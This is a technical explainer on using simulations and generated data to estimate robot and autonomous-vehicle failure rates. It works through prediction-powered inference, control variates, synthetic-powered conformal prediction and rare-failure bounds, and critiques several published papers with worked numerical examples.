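*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that draws the paired cases and the extra simulations from one distribution. The protocol is part of MetaFine, a platform for testing robots on tasks that need precise handling. A laboratory scans its workspace with a phone, and software turns the scan into a simulated scene using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents surfaces as a cloud of small translucent blobs. The platform then defines a range of object positions, samples all the test cases from it, and randomly picks which ones the laboratory must also run on the real robot, so the laboratory cannot choose convenient cases or take its extra simulations from somewhere else.

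The test task was to grasp a block shaped like the letter E. For π0 and a newer version, π0.5, the researchers ran 1,000 simulations, three separate sets of 20 paired trials, and 300 further real trials as a reference. These are the estimated success rates:

| Controller | 20 real trials alone, three sets | Same trials with PPI | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
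| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

The PPI estimates vary much less from set to set than estimates from the real trials alone. Their standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points rather than 11.5 for π0.5, and 2.9 rather than 5.8 for π0. Xu and colleagues conclude that PPI makes estimates from 20 trials substantially more stable.

However, the paper's own pair counts suggest that PPI does not reduce the spread of the estimates for either model. Over the 60 pairs for π0.5, the robot succeeded in both settings 29 times, only in reality 12 times, only in simulation 7 times, and in neither 12 times. The outcomes disagree on 19 of the 60 pairs, so the variance of the differences is about 0.31, while the variance of the real outcomes is 0.22. Across sets of 20 trials, the estimated success rate would therefore typically vary by about 12 points with PPI and 10 without. For π0, where 15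 of 60 pairs disagree, it would vary by about 11 points with or without PPI.

So the narrow spread in the table was probably luck, which is quite possible with only three sets. Pooling the sets shows no benefit either. For π0.5, the average of the real trials was 3.3 points from the reference and the PPI average was 4.0. For π0, the errors were 1.3 and 1.7 points, respectively.

The correlation between real and simulated outcomes was about 0.32 for π0.5 and 0.48 for π0. When real and simulated outcomes have equal variance, plain PPI improves on using the real trials alone only if the correlation is above 0.5. A tuned version that gives the simulations less weight can help at weaker correlations, but it needs enough pairs to set the weight. Averaging several simulated runs per case, as Badithela and colleagues did, might have raised the correlation here.

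## Decide how many real trials to run

PPI always gives the simulated average full weight, even when the simulator predicts real outcomes poorly. Engineers can instead adjust that weight. The formula for the best weight also shows how many real trials the simulations can replace.

### A weight on the simulator

With a weight λ on the simulated outcomes, the estimate becomes

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Y − λf) + (λ/N) Σ f

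with n pairs and N simulation-only cases, as before. Setting λ = 1 gives PPI, and λ = 0 gives the real trials alone. The simulator's bias cancels for any λ that engineers fix in advance. Statisticians call f a control variate, a quantity that is cheap to measure in bulk and tends to rise and fall with the one they want.

The variance of the estimate is

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n + λ² Var(f) / N

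where the covariance Cov(Y, f) measures how much real and simulated outcomes vary together. This is a quadratic in λ, so setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ = N/(N + n) × Cov(Y, f) / Var(f)

With this weight, the variance is

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated outcomes. Var(Y)/n is the variance from the real trials alone. With ample simulation, N/(N + n) is close to 1, so simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ².

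The delivery robot failed on 12 of 100 real trips and 9 of the 100 paired simulated trips, including 7 pairs where it failed on both. The covariance is 0.07 − 0.12 × 0.09 = 0.0592, and the variances are 0.1056 and 0.0819. This gives a correlation of about 0.64 and a best weight λ of about 0.72. The estimated failure rate is then 12% + 0.72 × (8% − 9%), or 11.3%. With this weight, the 100 pairs give about as much precision as 168 real trials alone, compared with about 150 at λ = 1.

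| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Real trials that 100 pairs are worth | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 104 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 119 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 156 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1,026 | 69% |

These figures assume unlimited simulation and a known λ. Because the rule squares the correlation, a simulator with a correlation of 0.4 saves only 16 real trials in 100.

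### More simulation soon stops helping

With 100 extra simulations, the robot's 100 pairs give as precise an estimate as 125 real trials alone. With 1,000 they match 158 trials, and with 10,000 they match 167. The limit is 168, however many simulations the company runs. To halve the remaining standard error, the company would need four times as many pairs or a correlation of 0.92.

Averaging several simulated runs of each case can raise the correlation because it reduces the effect of chance on the simulated result. Suppose chance accounts for half the variance of a single simulated run, and single runs have a correlation of 0.5 with real outcomes. Averaging 20 runs per case raises the correlation to 0.69 and increases the reduction in variance from 25% to 48%. SureSim combines this averaging with matched random seeds. Engineers must average the simulation-only cases in the same way, or the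 bias will no longer cancel.

Rebuilding real scenes more accurately can also help, but published correlations are easy to misread. *ReVeal*, for example, reports correlations between success rates, which are averages over many trials. The correlation that matters here is between individual paired trials, and it may be much lower.

Chance variation between real trials also limits how well a simulator can predict them. If two real runs of each case have a correlation of 0.5, no simulator can have a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71, with a single real run, unless engineers can match some of the randomness, such as a controller's seed. Repeating a few real trials therefore shows whether a better simulator could help.

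### Sim2Val on roads and on a walking robot

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied control variates to driving at NVIDIA in *Sim2Val*. They took recordings of real test drives, rebuilt each scene in a simulator, and had the same driving software drive it again. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then ran freely for eight. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulations at intersections, and 75 pairs and 423 further simulations on curvy roads.

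The two measures were the distance to the nearest vehicle and the deviation from the lane centre. For both, the correlation was above 0.9, and the variance fell by 69.5% to 82.9%. In the best case, the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives.

The correlation in that case was 0.995, so the 1 − ρ² rule would have allowed a 99% reduction. The actual reduction was smaller because each pair had fewer than six extra simulations, and most of the remaining variance came from the simulated average. With a simulator this good, running many more simulations is worthwhile. But the distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends heavily on the recorded traffic, which is the same on both sides of a pair. The correlation for collisions could be much lower.

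When the raw correlation is low, Luo and colleagues train a small neural network, which they call a metric correlator function, to predict the real result from the simulated result and features of the scene. They use its prediction in place of f. In tests on the nuPlan driving dataset, where one simulation predicted the results of another that needed more computation, the correlator increased the largest reduction in variance at intersections from 22% to 35%.

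It helped much less with a four-legged robot following speed commands. There were 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations, and the raw correlation was only 0.07. Training the correlator on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was only about 6% lower than with the 200 real trials alone. According to the paper, matching this without simulation would take 38% more real tests. That figure comes from 145 pairs matching 200 real trials, which leaves out the 50 pairs used for training. Including them brings the total to 195 pairs, so the saving is five trials.

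A correlator trained on some of the pairs therefore has to make up for losing them. With ample simulation, it does so only if

(1 − ρ_new²) / (n − n_fit) < (1 − ρ_old²) / n

where n_fit is the number of pairs used for training. The condition printed in *Sim2Val* leaves out this loss. If a correlator uses a fifth of the pairs to raise the correlation from 0.79 to 0.83, the variance increases by about 3%.

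Engineers can avoid the loss by training on other data, such as trials of earlier software. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) combines such data with cross-fitting, so that every real trial of the current software also counts towards the estimate. Using results from five earlier versions of a driving program, it cut the variance of the estimate for a sixth by 38.4%. The older results only train the predictor, so they don't have to match deployment conditions, but the cases in the estimate itself do.

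### Intervals from an estimated variance

*Sim2Val* computes an interval from the estimated variance, using the normal approximation or Chebyshev's inequality. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, but it requires the true variance. Badithela and colleagues object that a variance estimated from a few pairs can be too low, so the interval has no guaranteed coverage for a finite sample.

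Their tests on artificial scores used 100 pairs and up to 10,000 further simulations. As the number of simulations increased, coverage fell below the stated level, except at stricter confidence levels such as 99%. The failure is surprisingly large, because Chebyshev's limits at 90% confidence lie 3.2 standard errors from the estimate. If the estimate is roughly normal, coverage falls below 90% only when the standard error is too small by almost half, which is unlikely with 100 pairs. The implementation may have contributed to the failure, but the objection holds regardless.

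Chebyshev's inequality is also a poor choice for very high confidence. At 99.99%, the limits are 100 standard errors from the estimate, so the interval is usually too wide to be useful.

*Sim2Val* reports variances for its experiments, but not the coverage of its intervals. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend checking such intervals against physical measurements, both for coverage and for whether they are narrow enough to be informative.

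### Estimating the weight from few pairs

The 1 − ρ² rule assumes that engineers know the best λ. If they estimate it from the same few pairs, errors in λ add variance. Mani and colleagues worked out when this cost exceeds the benefit. For normally distributed outcomes and unlimited simulation, an estimated weight beats real trials alone only if the size of the correlation is above

1/√(n − 2)

when all n pairs supply both λ and the estimate, or above

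1/√(n/2 − 2)

with cross-fitting on two halves of the pairs. With 20 pairs, the thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35. At a correlation of 0.3, cross-fitting would therefore make the variance about 3% larger than from the 20 real trials alone, although the 1 − ρ² rule promises a 9% reduction. With 100 pairs, the thresholds are only 0.10 and 0.14.

These thresholds can be too low for other kinds of data. In an experiment with predictions from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, the correlation was 0.81. Under the formula, cross-fitting should help with eight or more labels, but it began to help only at about 20.

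Mani and colleagues also give an exact formula that holds for any distribution. By this formula, the delivery robot's 100 cross-fitted pairs are equivalent to only about 132 real trials, compared with roughly 150 when λ is fixed at 1. Each half of the pairs contains only four or five simulated failures, too few to estimate λ well.

Using all the pairs for both purposes can make the usual variance formula understate the error. The formula treats λ as known, so it always gives a smaller error than for real trials alone, even when the true error is larger. In the protein experiment with 20 labels, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

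It is safer to fix λ before the main trials, using a pilot or results from earlier software. The choice doesn't have to be precise. For the robot, any fixed λ between 0.45 and 1 makes the 100 pairs worth at least 150 real trials.

### Choose real trials by their simulated results

The company can also use the simulations to decide which trips to drive. It first simulates all 10,100 trips and sorts them by whether they fail or succeed in simulation. If 8% fail, it randomly draws 8 of its 100 real trips from the failures and 92 from the successes. The estimate is the average of the 100 real outcomes. At the rates in the pairs, this has the same variance as using the best λ, so the 100 trips again give as precise an estimate as about 168 would without the simulations, and the company doesn't have to estimate a weight. To get a narrower interval from the lower variance, it needs an interval formula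 that accounts for the two groups.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this approach, called proportional stratified sampling, in a similar setting. Every language model output in their study had both an automatic score and a human label, so they could calculate each method's true error. Sorting the outputs into ten groups by score captured most of the benefit the scores could provide, and the best correction with fixed weights then reduced the average squared error by only another 1.00–5.27% in their main tests.

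Active methods go further and run more real trials where they expect to learn more. The sample is then no longer uniformly random, so the estimate must correct for how it was drawn. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives each case i its own probability πᵢ of a real label and uses

estimate = (1/M) Σ [λfᵢ + (Yᵢ − λfᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ]

where M is the number of cases, and ξᵢ is 1 if case i gets a real label and 0 otherwise. A case with half the usual chance of selection counts double when it is selected. This replaces uniform sampling with the requirement that every case has a known, nonzero chance of a real trial.

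The gain depends on guessing correctly where the simulator is unreliable. Suppose half the robot's trips are on quiet streets, where the real-minus-simulated differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, and half are on busy streets, where it is 0.35. Driving 30 quiet trips and 70 busy ones gives a variance 14% lower than driving 50 of each. If the company guesses wrong and drives 70 quiet trips and 30 busy ones, the variance is 52% higher than with the even split.

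Liu and colleagues found that such methods often lose to simple stratification. Across 19 question-answering systems, one active method beat uniform sampling for 18 but proportional stratification for only four. Another method, which used a pilot to decide how many labels to collect in each group, did better for 17 systems than a method based on the scores alone. However, when the pilot labels also counted in the final estimate, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.09–93.54% of the time.

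Some active methods map how performance varies across conditions instead of estimating an average. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot arm, varying object position, table height and camera angle. They ran 2,331 real trials to get a complete map, then tested how quickly different methods could reproduce it. Their method started with 30 random trials, then repeatedly chose the most informative setting to try next. It typically matched the accuracy of 100 random trials with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

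*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used corrected simulator results to look for failures, and found up to twice as many as random sampling or other active methods. Because both approaches select cases by rank, many cases have no chance of a real trial, so weighting can't recover the field failure rate. Engineers who want to find failures and also state a bound need a separate random sample for the bound.

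### Compare the costs

Extra simulations are worth their cost only up to a point. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget, as in an appendix to *Sim2Val*, gives

simulations per real trial = ρ/√(1 − ρ²) × √(cost of a real trial / cost of a simulation)

where the simulations include the paired ones. For the robot, the first factor is about 0.83. If a real trip costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the company should run about eight simulations per real trip. Its actual ratio of 101 would be best only if a real trip cost about 15,000 times as much.

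When simulations are expensive, it can be better to spend the whole budget on real trials. If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.64, simulation is worthwhile only if a real trial costs more than about eight times as much as a simulated one. At a correlation of 0.3, a real trial must cost more than about 42 times as much. These ratios don't include the cost of building the simulator.

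### Run a pilot and fix the plan

Engineers rarely know ρ in advance. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) proposes a two-stage design that uses a pilot to estimate the variances, then uses them to divide the remaining budget between labelled and unlabelled cases. For a robot, the procedure could look like this.

1. Draw about 30 cases at random from the field distribution and run each one in reality and in simulation.
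2. Estimate ρ and its uncertainty. If 30 pairs have a correlation of 0.64, the standard 95% interval for normally distributed outcomes runs from 0.36 to 0.81. At those limits, 100 pairs would be worth anywhere from 115 to about 290 real trials. Thirty delivery trips would include only three or four real failures, so the true uncertainty is even greater.
3. Compare the costs, using the lower end of the interval for ρ as well as the estimate. If simulation pays only at the estimate, the case for it is weak.
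4. Choose the number of pairs. With ample simulation, a target standard error s requires (1 − ρ²) × Var(Y)/s² pairs. For a standard error of two percentage points, the delivery company needs 157 pairs if ρ is 0.64, 230 if it is 0.36, and 264 real trials if it uses no simulation.
5. Generate many artificial datasets with the pilot's failure rates and compute the planned bound on each. Finite-sample bounds benefit less from simulation than the variance formula suggests, so they may need more pairs.
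6. Write down λ, the numbers of real and simulated trials, the rule for drawing cases and the interval method. Then draw new cases for the main trials and leave the pilot out of the estimate.

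## Set a prediction threshold from few real and many generated examples

PPI corrects an average, but a prediction region needs a threshold. At a 95% target, split conformal prediction needs at least 19 real cases to set a useful one. Even a large dataset can have too few, because engineers often want coverage for each type of object or group of patients, and each type or group needs its own calibration cases. A generative model can supply thousands of labelled examples, but they may not represent real cases well.

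### Why pooling loses the guarantee

The simplest approach is to put 15 real and 1,000 generated scores into one list and calibrate as usual. The threshold is then the 966th smallest of the 1,015 scores. If the generated examples are much easier for the model than real ones, all 15 real scores may be higher than every generated score. In that case, the threshold is a generated score, and the region will rarely contain the true answer for a real example.

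The rank argument fails because the new case is exchangeable only with the 15 real cases. It is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks among the real scores, but this doesn't determine its rank among all 1,016 scores. Adding the 15 real scores also moves the threshold by at most about 15 places. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* that when real cases are so heavily outnumbered, calibrating on the pooled data performs much like calibrating on the synthetic data alone.

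### Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference

In Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference (SPI), Bashari and colleagues use the generated scores to choose the threshold, but only within limits set by the real scores. The method takes m real and N generated cases and has three steps.

1. Compute a window for each rank. Together, the real cases and the new case have m + 1 scores. If real and generated scores had the same distribution, the r-th smallest of these would fall between the generated scores ranked k − 1 and k with probability

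   p(k) = C(k + r − 2, r − 1) × C(N + m − k − r + 2, m − r + 1) / C(N + m + 1, m + 1)

   where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Let F(t) be the sum of p(1) to p(t). The window runs from the largest t with F(t − 1) ≤ β/2 to the smallest t with F(t) ≥ 1 − β/2. It would then contain the r-th score with probability at least 1 − β, where β is a setting that engineers choose.

2. Map real scores to generated ones. For each possible answer to the new case, compute the score and find its rank among the real scores. Replace it with the nearest generated score at or below it in that rank's window. A score above the window maps to the window's top, and a score below it maps to the bottom.

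3. Put the answer in the region if its mapped score is no larger than the generated score at position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉.

Engineers don't have to run these steps for every possible answer, because they reduce to a single threshold:

threshold = max(min(Q, S_high), S_low)

Q is the generated score one place above the position in step 3. S_low is the real score with the highest rank whose window ends at or before that position, and S_high is the real score with the highest rank whose window starts at or before that position. If the rank for S_high is m + 1, there is no such real score and S_high is infinite. SPI uses Q as the threshold, but raises it to S_low if Q is below S_low and lowers it to S_high if Q is above S_high.

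### Coverage with good and bad generated data

Bashari and colleagues prove two theorems about SPI. One says that coverage is between

1 − α − β − ε and 1 − α + β + ε + 1/(N + 1)

where ε measures how far apart the real and generated scores are. To compute it, take samples of m + 1 scores from each distribution, find the total variation distance between their r-th smallest scores, and average over all r. Coverage is therefore close to the target when the score distributions agree and β is small. With β = 0.4, the value in the experiments, the theorem promises only 55% coverage at a 95% target, even if the distributions are identical. Actual coverage is usually much closer to the target, because the proof allows for an extreme case in which every score falls outside its window.

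The other theorem gives a floor that holds for any generated data:

coverage ≥ (number of ranks whose window ends at or before the position in step 3) / (m + 1)

The new case is equally likely to have any of the m + 1 ranks. If its window ends at or before that position, step 2 can't map its score any higher, so the region must contain the true answer.

This proof doesn't use the distribution of the generated scores, so engineers can adjust the generated data to match the real calibration cases. They can rescale the scores or keep only the best-matching subsets, as long as they decide in advance how many examples to keep. With PPI, by contrast, tuning a simulator on the same pairs used to correct it makes the interval too short.

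### Fifteen real cases and a thousand generated ones

Take m = 15, N = 1,000, α = 0.05 and β = 0.4. The position in step 3 is ⌈0.95 × 1,001⌉ = 951. For rank 15, F(951) is about 0.810, just above the required 0.8, so the window ends at or before position 951. For rank 16, F(951) is about 0.443, so the window starts before position 951 and ends after it. S_low is therefore the largest of the 15 real scores and S_high is infinite, which gives

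threshold = max(952nd smallest generated score, largest real score)

The floor is 15/16, or 93.75%. The real data set this floor, and the generated data determine how far above it the threshold goes.

Suppose the scores are errors in centimetres and the largest real error is 13. If the 952nd generated error is 9, the region is the estimate plus or minus 13 centimetres. If that generated error is 16, the region widens to plus or minus 16. A generator that produces unrealistically hard examples could widen the region to plus or minus 200, which is still safe but too wide to be useful.

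However, engineers can get the same floor without generated data by using the largest real score as the threshold. Coverage then averages 93.75%, but it varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about six percentage points, and there is about a 9% chance that it is below 85%. If the generated scores have exactly the right distribution, SPI raises average coverage to about 96.5%, reduces the standard deviation to about two points, and makes coverage much below 95% very unlikely. If the generated examples are too easy, SPI's threshold is usually the largest real score, and coverage varies as much as it would without them.

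The floor also depends on β. If β is below about 0.38, the floor drops to 14/16, or 87.5%. Engineers can calculate the floor before collecting any data, and Bashari and colleagues show how to search for the smallest β that gives a chosen floor.

### Tests on photographs and medical records

Bashari and colleagues tested SPI on 30 types of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each type, they used 15 real photographs and 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The classifier was CLIP, which matches images to text, and the prediction region was a set of possible labels. They aimed for this set to contain the correct label 95% of the time for each type, and repeated the test 100 times.

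With real photographs alone, the set always contained all 30 labels. With generated images alone, coverage was below 95% for 22 of the 30 types. SPI's coverage ranged from 93.6% to 99.4%, which is consistent with the floor given sampling error. The table gives coverage for five types, with the average number of labels in brackets. The last column comes from the same researchers' tests at a 90% target. At that target, split conformal prediction with 15 cases uses the largest real score as its threshold.

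| Type | Generated images alone | SPI | Largest real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 56.7% (2.3) | 94.1% (4.2) | 94.1% (4.0) |
| Rock beauty (a fish) | 68.5% (3.5) | 94.2% (5.5) | 94.2% (5.1) |
| Admiral (a butterfly) | 0.6% (3.6) | 93.6% (5.8) | 93.6% (5.6) |
| Magpie | 93.6% (1.9) | 95.7% (3.1) | 93.5% (3.0) |
| Lighter | 95.2% (3.9) | 96.8% (5.8) | 94.2% (5.4) |

The drop from 30 labels to about five therefore comes almost entirely from accepting a floor of 93.75% instead of 95%. The generated images did not increase coverage for huskies, but for magpies they raised it by two points and reduced its standard deviation from about six points to two.

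The result for the admiral may be due to the word's ambiguity. The prompt was "A photo of a" followed by the type's name, so the generator may have produced naval officers. CLIP almost never recognised the real butterflies as admirals. If it recognised the officers, the generated scores would have been very low and the real ones very high.

A different generator, FLUX, did better on some types and worse on others. With its images alone, coverage rose from 83.6% to 99.9% for papillon dogs but fell from 95.2% to 67.0% for lighters and from 80.4% to 31.7% for jays. Its husky images look realistic but gave only about 60% coverage. A team can't assume a generator is good enough for one type because it worked for another, or because its images look convincing.

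SPI can reduce coverage when there are already enough real cases. At a 90% target, 15 real photographs give informative sets without any generated images. With β = 0.4, SPI guarantees coverage of only 13/16, or 81.25%, and its coverage for huskies was 80.4%, compared with 94.1% from real photographs alone. Raising β to about 0.43 would raise that guarantee to 87.5%, which is still below the 90% that split conformal prediction guarantees.

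The extra data can also be real photographs of other types of object. In another test, Bashari and colleagues started with 100 other types and kept the 20 whose scores best matched those of the calibration cases. At a 98% coverage target, this selection reduced the average prediction set for torches from 10.3 labels to 7.6, with coverage of 98.4%.

They also used SPI to predict how much medical care people would use, with 15 recent records and 1,000 from an earlier survey for each age group. At a 90% target, SPI and calibrating on the earlier records alone both gave coverage close to 90%. But the earlier records were real and came from the same survey programme, so the result is weak evidence about data from a generative model.

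### What the real cases must represent

The floor holds only if the real calibration cases are exchangeable with field cases. For example, there are 25 labelled photographs of the Tango satellite in orbit, which is enough to calibrate a 95% region without synthetic data. But if they all came from one approach in one kind of light, they could be a poor sample of the next mission's images, and adding translated renderings to the calibration would not restore the guarantee.

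The floor also holds only on average, not for every subgroup or input. Bashari and colleagues ran another test with 15 real photographs spread over all 30 types. At least half the types had no real photograph, so SPI could meet its floor on average while missing some types almost every time. Guaranteeing coverage for each type took 15 real photographs of each, or 450 in total. Bashari and colleagues leave coverage for particular kinds of input, such as dark or blurred images, to future work.

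### Extending the method to other errors

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (GESPI) applies the same idea to any method that can keep an error rate below a chosen level. It runs the method three times: on the real data at level α, on the real data at a looser level α + ε, and on the pooled data at level α. Here ε is the extra error that engineers will tolerate if the synthetic data are poor. For prediction regions, the result is

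region = real at α ∩ (pooled at α ∪ real at α + ε)

The region always contains the real-data region at α + ε, so its error rate is at most α + ε no matter what synthetic data are used. As the synthetic data improve, the error rate can approach α.

With 15 real cases, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the looser run uses the largest real score, so GESPI gives almost the same threshold as SPI. If ε were below 0.0125, even the looser run would return every possible answer, so the synthetic data couldn't help. Bashari and colleagues found that GESPI came closer to the target than SPI when there were few synthetic examples, because its pooled run also includes the real cases.

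GESPI can also test a claim about a failure rate. It accepts the claim if the real data support it at level α, or if the pooled data support it at level α and the real data support it at level α + ε. Suppose the delivery company wants to show that its robot fails on fewer than 18% of trips, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.03. If the true rate were 18%, the chance of 12 or fewer failures in 100 real trips would be about 7.1%, which is too high for the 5% test but low enough for the 8% test. The pooled trips easily support the claim, since the robot failed in only 8% of the 10,000 simulations, so GESPI accepts it.

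But the company can guarantee only 92% confidence, and its 100 real trips already support the 18% cap at that level. Prediction regions have the same limit, because GESPI's region is never smaller than the region built from real data alone at α + ε. Synthetic data therefore can't improve the worst-case claim. They can bring the actual error rate closer to α and make it vary less, but only if they are good. A safety case would need separate evidence that they are.

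Bashari and colleagues suggest first testing whether the synthetic and real data have significantly different error rates, and using only the real data if they do. With 15 real cases, such a test can detect only large differences. If the generated threshold covers 95% of real cases, three or more of the 15 real scores will exceed it about 4% of the time, so three would be a reasonable warning level. The warning would almost always appear if coverage were 57%, but only about 40% of the time if it were 85%.

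A protein experiment shows how few real cases GESPI can work with. AlphaFold predicts the position of each residue (building block) in a protein, and the researchers wanted to withhold the unreliable predictions. They measured error as the share of a protein's residues that they accepted even though the predicted position was off by more than 3 ångströms. They used 10 real proteins and up to 1,000 related sequences, whose errors they estimated from AlphaFold's own confidence scores. On one accurately predicted protein, calibrating on real data alone withheld about 91% of residues, while GESPI withheld about 48%, and neither method accepted a position that was off by more than 3 ångströms.

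This guarantee also depends on the assumption that at most half the residues in a protein could be wrong. The calibration method, conformal risk control, includes an allowance equal to the largest error the next protein could have, divided by one more than the number of real proteins. With 10 real proteins, the allowance would be 1/11, or 9.1%, if every residue could be wrong, and a 5% target would be out of reach. Assuming that at most half could be wrong reduces the allowance to 4.5%. A protein with more errors would violate the assumption, even if the real proteins were a perfect random sample.

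*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead bases its guarantee on exchangeability between tasks. This method may suit a company that has real and simulated results from many towns but few real cases in a new town.

### PPI-based risk control

SPI and GESPI's prediction regions guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets. Engineers may want a stronger statement, such as "with 90% confidence, this threshold covers at least 85% of cases." *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) uses PPI to set such a threshold from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. A model fills in the missing labels, and the labelled cases are used to correct its mistakes.

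1. List the candidate thresholds from largest to smallest.
2. For each one, find the miss rate on the unlabelled cases using the model's labels. Then add the average difference between the true and model-labelled misses on the labelled cases.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on this corrected miss rate.
4. Move down the list until the bound is no longer below the permitted rate, and use the last threshold that passed.

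Stopping at the first failure is what allows engineers to test many thresholds without dividing the error allowance between them.

The delivery company lost some precision in its PPI bound by splitting its allowance between the simulated average and the rectifier. Einbinder and colleagues avoid this by dividing the N unlabelled cases into n equal blocks, one for each labelled case. They add each block's average to the corresponding labelled difference, which gives n independent values with the right mean. They then compute a single bound from these values. But with few labels, splitting the allowance worked better in their tests because it let them use exact binomial bounds.

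One test of the method used ImageNet images labelled by a classifier that was right about 81% of the time. The goal was at least 85% coverage with 90% confidence. Treating the classifier's labels as true gave too little coverage, because the classifier always rates its first choice at least as highly as the true label. A version based on the normal approximation also failed with 130 labelled images, falling below 85% coverage in 18% of repetitions, more than the permitted 10%. The finite-sample versions kept their guarantee.

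This method needs real unlabelled inputs from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A spacecraft team could use unlabelled flight photographs, but it would lose the guarantee if it replaced them with rendered or generated images. SPI and GESPI accept such images, but their worst-case guarantees depend entirely on the real labelled cases.

### Guarantees about the generator's own output

Some papers attach conformal guarantees to the generated data themselves. Vishwakarma, Modi and Seshagiri (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Synthetic Data through Conformal Adversarial Generation*, add conformal scores to the training of a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. Their main theorem is

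Pr(G(z, y) is in the region) ≥ 1 − α

where G(z, y) is the example that the generator produces from random input z and label y. So the theorem is about where generated examples fall, and it gives no coverage for field cases. One of their scores is the distance from the average real example. A generator that always produced that average would get a perfect score, yet it would be useless for calibration.

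The proof also assumes that real and generated scores are exchangeable, which is what a safety engineer would need to establish. The experiments do not show that the new training brings real and generated data closer together. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between them was 0.142 with the new training and 0.138 without it, and the Wasserstein distance rose from 0.147 to 0.163. An engineer calibrating on this generator's output would still need real labelled cases to get a lower bound on coverage in the field.

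## Bound a rare failure rate

PPI corrected the delivery company's simulated average because some of the 100 real trips had failed. A robot fit for public streets should fail far less often than one trip in eight, so the company may see no failures in real trips with a later version.

### The 3/n cap

Suppose the company improves its robot and then drives 300 randomly chosen trips without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the trips are independent. The 95% cap is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

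p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 trips without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trips without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from driving. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the US, which was about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013.

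Methods for averages don't lower this cap. If the robot completes all 300 trips on the street and in their paired simulations, every real-minus-simulated difference is zero. The normal interval for the rectifier then has zero width, and the finite-sample interval that Abraham recommends has an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is again 0.99%.

The Risk Estimation Fidelity test fails in the same way, because two estimated rates of zero agree within any tolerance. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the test, warn that a simulator may then pass by being wrong in the same direction as the small real sample.

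### Failures that simulation misses

The arguments about q and s below are this section's own derivations from basic probability, not published results.

Every real failure happens on a trip that either fails or passes in simulation. Let q be the probability that a random trip fails on the street but passes in simulation. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + q

A million clean simulations cap the first term at about three in a million. But only paired trials provide evidence about q, and if none of n pairs shows a missed failure, the 95% cap on q is again about 3/n. With 300 clean pairs and a million clean simulations, the company can therefore claim a real failure rate of at most about 1%, the same bound the 300 real trips give without simulation.

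A better calculation can't remove this limit. Suppose the robot never fails in one town but fails on 1% of trips in another, always in a way that the simulator leaves out. The million simulations would give the same results for both towns, so only the 300 real trips could distinguish them. In the second town, all 300 trips would still be clean about 5% of the time. A lower cap on the failure rate therefore requires an assumption that rules out the second town.

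False alarms, in which the robot fails only in simulation, do much less harm than missed hazards. They raise the simulated failure rate, so the cap becomes looser but stays valid. They also waste engineers' time on faults that don't exist. A missed hazard makes the simulated rate too low, and the robot goes onto the street with the fault still in it. Zhao and colleagues call missed hazards catastrophic and say that false alarms may be tolerable. They suggest changing Risk Estimation Fidelity, which treats both kinds of error alike, to reflect this difference.

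Engineers can trade one error for the other by making the simulator harsher, for example with slipperier pavements. This is worthwhile only up to a point, because a simulator in which every trip fails misses no failures but only caps the failure rate at 100%.

### What would break the limit

Let s be the share of real failures that simulation reproduces. The simulated robot fails on at least those trips, so the simulated failure rate is at least s times the real one. Dividing by s gives

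real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate / s

If the company knew that s was at least 0.5, a million simulations with no failures would cap the real failure rate at about six in a million, less than a thousandth of the cap from 300 pairs.

However, s is a share of failures, so the company can't estimate it from clean trials. It needs real failures to replay in the simulator. If the simulator reproduces ten out of ten, the lower 95% limit on s solves s^10 = 0.05, which gives s ≥ 0.74. To get 95% confidence in the final cap, the company can split the 5% error allowance equally between s and the simulated rate. Then s is at least 0.69 and the simulated rate is at most 3.7 in a million, so the real failure rate is at most about 5.3 in a million.

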